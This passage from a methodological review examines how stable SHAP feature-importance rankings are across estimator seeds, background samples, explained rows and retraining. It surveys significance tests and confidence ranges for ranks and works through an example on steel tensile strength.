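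Retraining would not have exposed this. When Khan and colleagues trained the full model on five different periods, the rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 and the top three inputs never changed. They conclude that a statement about the second most important driver describes one fitted model rather than the plant.

Researchers' expectations can also influence which inputs they choose. In *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026) studied classifiers that decide whether a jet, a narrow spray of particles from a collision, began with a quark or a gluon. According to theory and earlier studies, the number of particles is the best clue. With four standard inputs, SHAP instead ranked a measure of how energy is spread within the jet first, and the width of the jet appeared to have the wrong sign. Vent and colleagues attributed this to correlations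 among the inputs. They first replaced the width with a less correlated measure of the jet's shape. With a different set of correlated inputs, the number of particles ranked first, but the energy measure appeared to have the wrong sign. They finally chose three roughly uncorrelated inputs, for which the number of particles again ranked first and the SHAP values matched their expectations.

Their diagnosis has a sound basis, because marginal SHAP does ignore these correlations. They also had separate evidence from the internal features of a larger network, where the main direction of variation closely followed the number of particles. But once researchers have adjusted the inputs until the SHAP values match their expectations, that match is no longer an independent test. The classifier's performance could not settle the question either, because the area under the ROC curve was almost the same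 with the four standard inputs (0.863) as with the final three (0.865).

A prediction written down before anyone computes the ranking is a better test. If an expert names the top three of ten inputs in advance, a random ranking would put the same three inputs on top with probability 1 in 120. Rankings from flawed networks aren't random, though, because an input that is merely correlated with the cause also tends to score well. The most useful predictions therefore concern cases where the physical explanation and the obvious correlation imply different rankings.

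### Finding hypotheses and checking models

SHAP can still be useful to a scientist. A network trained on millions of rows may pick up a relation that nobody had thought to look for, and a SHAP ranking is an easy way to notice it. A hypothesis doesn't need to be proved when someone proposes it, so the standard of evidence can be lower, provided that a separate test follows.

Higgs and colleagues cite the example of Hunt and Turner (2024), who trained boosted trees to predict the properties of the low-pressure systems that bring much of the monsoon rain to South Asia. Before training, Hunt and Turner removed inputs until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more. According to Higgs and colleagues, the SHAP values led to new insight into how the systems intensify. Removing correlated inputs makes the credit SHAP gives each input less ambiguous, but an input that remains may still stand in for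 one that was removed.

The link between cold air outbreaks and slantwise convection is a hypothesis of the same kind. Because the training data came from a simulation, researchers could test the link by rerunning the simulation with colder or warmer air near the surface and checking whether the fluxes change as the network predicts. This would change the simulated atmosphere itself, not just the input of a network.

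SHAP is more directly useful for questions about the model itself. Ismaili and colleagues want to use their network inside a climate model, where its errors could grow through feedback. For a version without vertical velocity, they used signed SHAP values to estimate the effect of making one level of the atmosphere slightly warmer, moister or faster. The disturbance should fade if the predicted fluxes carry the excess away to neighbouring levels. The fluxes did so for temperature at every level, but they tended to increase the excess for moisture in the two lowest levels and for momentum near the surface.

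The developers can use this result to decide where to look for instability, regardless of how the real atmosphere behaves. But it covers only one step and one variable at a time. To find out whether the network is stable, they would have to run it inside the climate model or analyse how disturbances grow in the combined system.

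## Testing and reporting a ranking

Before relying on a ranking, an analyst needs to know whether another run would give the same order. Repeating the whole analysis shows how much the ranking varies, but not why. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports that, on elite football data, the average rank correlation between runs with different seeds was 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network. If each seed also changed the background rows, those figures would combine two sources of variation that need different remedies.

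### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the sources, change one and keep the others fixed:

1. *Estimator.* Rerun the SHAP software with new seeds on the same network, background rows and explained rows.
2. *Background.* Redraw the background rows from the same population.
3. *Explained rows.* Resample the rows whose SHAP values enter the average.
4. *Training.* Retrain the network with new seeds on the same training rows, and then on new or resampled training rows.

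In every run, record all the scores, not just the order, to see how much the gaps between features vary.

An analyst with exact SHAP values can skip the first step. With DeepSHAP, it is better to compare the values against permutation sampling on a few rows than to do the reruns.

Software can make it hard to vary the background alone. Hwang and colleagues report that KernelSHAP's coalition seed has no effect when the budget covers only some of the coalitions, so redrawing the background also brings in new estimation noise. Because the variances of independent errors add, one can subtract the variance of this noise from the total. Suppose the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.03 when only the estimator is rerun and 0.05 when the background is redrawn too. The background alone then contributes a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05^2-0.03^2}=0.04$.

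Counts of unstable pairs can't be added across sources of variation, because two sources that each leave a pair just below the threshold for instability can together push it over. For the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues concluded that the models account for about 63 percent of the instability, but that figure is the number of unstable pairs with a shared test set divided by the number with separate test sets, which is not a share of the variation.

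The effect of one source can also depend on another. Repeating the background redraws on two or three of the retrained networks shows whether their effect differs much between networks.

The third step takes almost no computation. With a fixed background, a row's SHAP values don't depend on which other rows the analyst explains, so it is enough to save and resample the values. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, show why this step is worthwhile. They used a boosted-tree regressor that predicted bicycle rentals with an $R^2$ of 0.94 on test rows, and ranked its features on 1,000 separate samples of 50 explained rows. One order appeared in 69 percent of the samples, and another, with month and working day in different places, appeared in 29 percent. For hourly data, resampling whole days or weeks is safer because neighbouring hours resemble each other.

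### Which claim needs which repetitions

The repetitions have to vary everything that the claim generalizes over.

| Claim | What must change between runs |
|---|---|
| In this network, A outranks B on these rows and against these background rows | Estimator seed |
| In this network, A outranks B for cases like these, against this background population | Also the background and explained rows |
| In networks trained this way on this table, A usually outranks B | Also the training seed |
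| A contributes more than B to predicting this outcome in this population | Also the training data |

A bank that has to explain the network it uses for lending can test the ranking without retraining, because only that network is used for its decisions. A scientist who wants to describe the phenomenon needs to retrain on new data. Repeating the test many times still doesn't show that an input causes the outcome.

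The confidence intervals of Whitehouse and colleagues can provide statistical support for the last claim in the table, because they describe the true relationship instead of one fitted model. However, the method uses composite rows, which mix values from different rows, and it requires that no combination of values be too much more common in them than in the data. For two normally distributed inputs, this condition fails once the correlation reaches 0.5, although Whitehouse and colleagues call it mild. The intervals are therefore least dependable for correlated inputs, even though those are the inputs for which they would be most useful.

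### Tests for the top of a ranking

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether sampling noise could have produced the top of a ranking. They treat the estimated scores as independent and normally distributed around the true scores, with known variances. For the top-ranked feature, the null hypothesis is that some other feature's true score is at least as high, so rejecting it requires evidence that the top-ranked feature's true score is higher than each of the others.

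The test also has to allow for the fact that the analyst picked this feature because it came first. It therefore asks how surprising the score would be among only those cases in which the feature wins. When the runner-up is the hardest competitor to rule out, this reduces to a simple condition:

$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}>z_{1-\alpha/2}.$$

Here $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the two highest scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard errors, and $\alpha$ is the error rate the analyst accepts. For $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is 1.96.

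If the top-ranked feature passes, the procedure tests the second feature against every feature below it, and continues down the ranking until a test fails. Under the assumptions, the probability that all the verified ranks are correct is at least $1-\alpha$. A variant verifies only which features belong in the top $K$, with $K$ fixed in advance. It compares each feature inside the group with each one outside and ignores the order within the group. An analyst can often verify a top five this way without being able to verify its order.

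Both procedures work on scores that already exist. Goldwasser and Hooker also propose two algorithms that keep sampling until the top $K$ passes. StableSHAP starts with 100 samples per feature. When it can't separate features $i$ and $j$, it estimates how many samples each would need:

$$n'=\frac{(V_i+V_j)\,z^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $V_i$ is the variance of a single sample for feature $i$, $\Delta$ is the estimated gap between the two scores, and $z$ is the same threshold as in the test. With $\alpha=0.1$, a gap of 0.02 and single-sample standard deviations of 0.2, this gives about 540 samples per feature. Halving the gap raises it to about 2,160. (In their experiments, they used a version that gives more samples to the noisier feature.) Computation therefore goes mainly to close competitors near the top. In one income prediction, marital status led by so much that it needed only the first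 100 samples.

After a failed test, StableSHAP discards the old samples for the two features and draws new ones. This keeps each new test valid, but the chance of at least one false result can still grow with repeated attempts. Two independent tests of a tied pair at the 10 percent level would give at least one false result 19 percent of the time. A cap of 10,000 samples per feature limits the number of attempts.

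The other algorithm, SPRT-SHAP, uses KernelSHAP, which estimates every feature's SHAP value from the same samples, so it cannot discard the data for just two features. Instead, SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test that remains valid however often it checks the results. In the experiments, it checked after every 1,000 samples, up to 50,000.

Goldwasser and Hooker tried these methods on small neural-network classifiers for five datasets, explaining 30 rows from each and repeating every explanation 50 times. When they applied the tests to existing scores, the error rate stayed within the limit in all 60 settings, even for the worst row. But the tests often verified very little. On the German Credit data, with a 5 percent limit, they could not confirm even the leading feature for more than a quarter of the rows.

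The next table gives the worst error rates of the two sampling algorithms across all five datasets.

| Method and goal | Worst error, 10% limit | Worst error, 20% limit | Datasets with no result (10%, 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableSHAP, order of top two | 8% | 16% | 0, 0 |
| StableSHAP, order of top five | 10% | 20% | 0, 0 |
| SPRT-SHAP, order of top two | 0% | 4% | 1, 1 |
| SPRT-SHAP, order of top five | – | 0% | 5, 4 |
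| SPRT-SHAP, members of top five | 0% | 8% | 0, 0 |

SPRT-SHAP rarely made mistakes, but it almost never ordered five features within its budget. StableSHAP's results also look a little better than they should, because the table includes only rows for which the algorithm finished in at least 90 percent of runs. Rows with features of similar importance are the most likely to be missing.

A verified ranking holds only for the network and background data used to compute it. If retraining produces the model $f=a$ half the time and $f=b$ the other half, one can verify each network's ranking to any confidence level, but the two rankings will contradict each other.

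A random draw of background rows can also put the wrong input first. A test on a million explained rows would then usually confirm the wrong order, because all the rows share the same background error.

### A report on five features

The independence assumption is doubtful for mean absolute SHAP because all the scores are averaged over the same rows. Neuhof and Benjamini avoid this assumption by directly testing the differences between features' scores.

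Suppose a network predicts the tensile strength of steel from five inputs. An analyst trains it 20 times on the same table. Each run uses a new training seed, a new background sample and new rows to explain from a large archive. The SHAP scores are in megapascals.

| Input | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon content | 30 | 3.0 |
| Furnace temperature | 18 | 2.5 |
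| Exit temperature | 17 | 2.6 |
| Manganese content | 16 | 2.4 |
| Air humidity | 5 | 1.2 |

The two temperatures are strongly correlated, and when one gets more credit, the other gets less. The gap between their scores therefore has a standard deviation of 4.5, compared with 3.6 if the scores varied independently. The analyst compares each pair of inputs with a paired t-test, which divides the average gap across the 20 runs by its standard error, the standard deviation of the gap divided by $\sqrt{20}$.

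The seven comparisons that involve carbon or humidity all give $t$ above 13. The other three are much closer:

| Pair | Average gap | Standard deviation of gap | $t$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace temperature, manganese | 2 | 3.8 | 2.35 | 0.03 |
| Exit temperature, manganese | 1 | 3.4 | 1.32 | 0.20 |
| Furnace temperature, exit temperature | 1 | 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.33 |

The first of these $p$-values would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 on its own, but the analyst has made ten comparisons. If all ten pairs were tied and the tests were independent, at least one $p$-value would fall below 0.05 by chance 40 percent of the time.

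Holm's method corrects for this. It sorts the $p$-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The seven clear comparisons pass, but the comparison of furnace temperature with manganese fails at the eighth threshold, 0.05/3 (about 0.017). The method remains valid when the comparisons depend on one another, as they do here because they share features.

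Neuhof and Benjamini convert such results into a range of possible ranks for each feature. The best possible rank is one more than the number of features that significantly outscore it, and the worst follows in the same way from the features it significantly outscores. With the usual assumptions of the t-test, all the ranges are correct together with probability of at least 95 percent. The analyst could then write:

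> Carbon content ranks first and air humidity fifth. Furnace temperature, exit temperature and manganese content share ranks 2 to 4, and 20 runs do not establish an order among them. These ranks hold jointly at 95 percent confidence for networks trained this way on this table.

The shared ranks don't mean that the three inputs are equally important, only that the evidence doesn't separate them.

More runs might separate furnace temperature from manganese without making the ranking from any single run reliable. With 100 runs and the same averages, the gap between the two would be highly significant ($t=5.3$), but a single retrained network would still rank manganese above furnace temperature about 30 percent of the time.

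A measure of overlap shows this better than a test. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) run an explanation method 50 times and compare the distributions of two features' scores. The distance between two distributions is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. For furnace temperature and manganese, it would be about 0.5 however many runs the analyst made. Conti, Parafita and Brando then report the longest list of top features in which the distance between every pair exceeds a threshold. The user chooses the threshold, so the list has no error rate.

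Conti and colleagues varied only the randomness in the explanation method. On two of their four classification datasets, SHAP gave nearly identical values every time, so features next to each other in the ranking had a distance of 1. Redrawing the background sample could still have changed their order.

### Many features and dependent runs

With thirty features there are 435 pairs, and the strictest threshold falls to about 0.0001. If a gap is half its standard deviation, about 15 runs give an even chance of detecting it in a single test, but the same chance under the strictest threshold requires about 60 runs. Neuhof and Benjamini's ranges are also conservative. In their simulations, ranges designed to be jointly correct 90 percent of the time were almost always correct.

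Deciding in advance to compare only a few features reduces the correction needed for multiple comparisons. For a related importance measure, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* suggests two other options. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, instead of the chance of making any error. A bootstrap method accounts for how the scores vary together, so its joint intervals are narrower than those from a correction that allows for every kind of dependence.

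Five runs give ten pairs of rankings, but Hwang and colleagues point out that those pairs share runs and are not ten independent observations. The sample size for a test is therefore five, and correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix the dependence.

Runs that share training data are also not fully independent. Khan and colleagues retrained their solar model on five periods, each containing all the earlier ones. The shortest made up more than half of the longest, so close agreement between the rankings is weaker evidence of stability than agreement across five separate periods would be. In the steel example, all 20 networks were trained on the same table, so the conclusions here are limited to that table. Splitting a large archive into separate parts and training networks on each would support a broader claim, although networks trained on less data may rank the inputs differently.

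### What a reader needs to know

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, R1 to R10, for studies that use feature attributions. The table compares it with what a reader needs in order to judge a published ranking.

| Information needed | Checklist item |
|---|---|
| Value function: marginal or conditional | R4 |
| Background: population, number of rows used and how they were chosen | R3 |
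| Estimator, software version and budget | R5 and R7, without the version |
| Explained sample: which rows and how many | R1, in part |
| Accuracy of the model on new data | None |
| Correlations among the inputs | R10, as a known cause of failure |
| Number of retrainings, and what changed between them | None |

The two gaps are serious for a ranking. One of Sarpong and Commey's own examples, a boosted-tree model of credit risk, satisfies the checklist even though they don't report the model's accuracy or whether retraining would change the result. They do report using 1,000 reference rows and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. The checklist has these gaps partly because it is for explanations of single predictions. Sarpong and Commey also list uncertainty from training as an open problem.

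Items R2 and R8 are also useful for rankings. R2 covers how the analyst defined and grouped the features. R8 is a sanity check, such as replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and recomputing the attributions. If the ranking hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the network learned. This could happen if one unscaled column contains much larger numbers than the rest.

Even a complete list of settings doesn't show how the ranking would change under other reasonable choices. Khan and colleagues recommend comparing two importance measures, retraining on different periods, removing or grouping redundant inputs, and splitting the results by season or sky condition. In their solar model, SHAP and permutation importance ranked the same three inputs highest, in the same order, and only removing redundant inputs showed how easily importance could shift between inputs.

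### What to do first on a small budget

Explaining 1,000 rows takes 62 million model evaluations with thirty features, 100 background rows and ten cycles of permutation sampling. A network that makes a million predictions per second needs about a minute for this, so 20 repetitions take about 20 minutes. At the much slower speed Hwang and colleagues reported on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 1,000 rows would take nearly three hours per run. Retraining the model adds the full training time to each repetition.

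Resampling the saved SHAP values should come first, because it takes almost no compute. For a claim about one deployed network, the next step is to redraw the background about five times. For a broader claim, it is more efficient to retrain about five times, changing the seed, the background and the explained rows together each time. If the claim also covers other data, the training rows have to change as well. If the gap between two inputs is large compared with the total variation, there is no need to find out where the variation comes from.

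If the gap is too small, the analyst can test each source of variation separately, starting with the one that takes the least computation. Using more samples to estimate the SHAP values reduces estimation noise, and using more background rows reduces the error from drawing them at random. If retraining causes most of the variation, neither will help much, but the analyst can average over models or score correlated inputs as a group.

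Five runs can establish only large differences. When Holm's method is applied to ten pairs, the first gap tested must be at least 2.5 times its standard deviation to pass with five runs, compared with 0.7 times with 20 runs. In the steel example, carbon's lead over furnace temperature is 3 times its standard deviation, and the gap between humidity and each other input is at least 4 times its standard deviation. With the same averages and standard deviations, five runs would have been enough to identify carbon as the highest-ranked input and humidity as the lowest.
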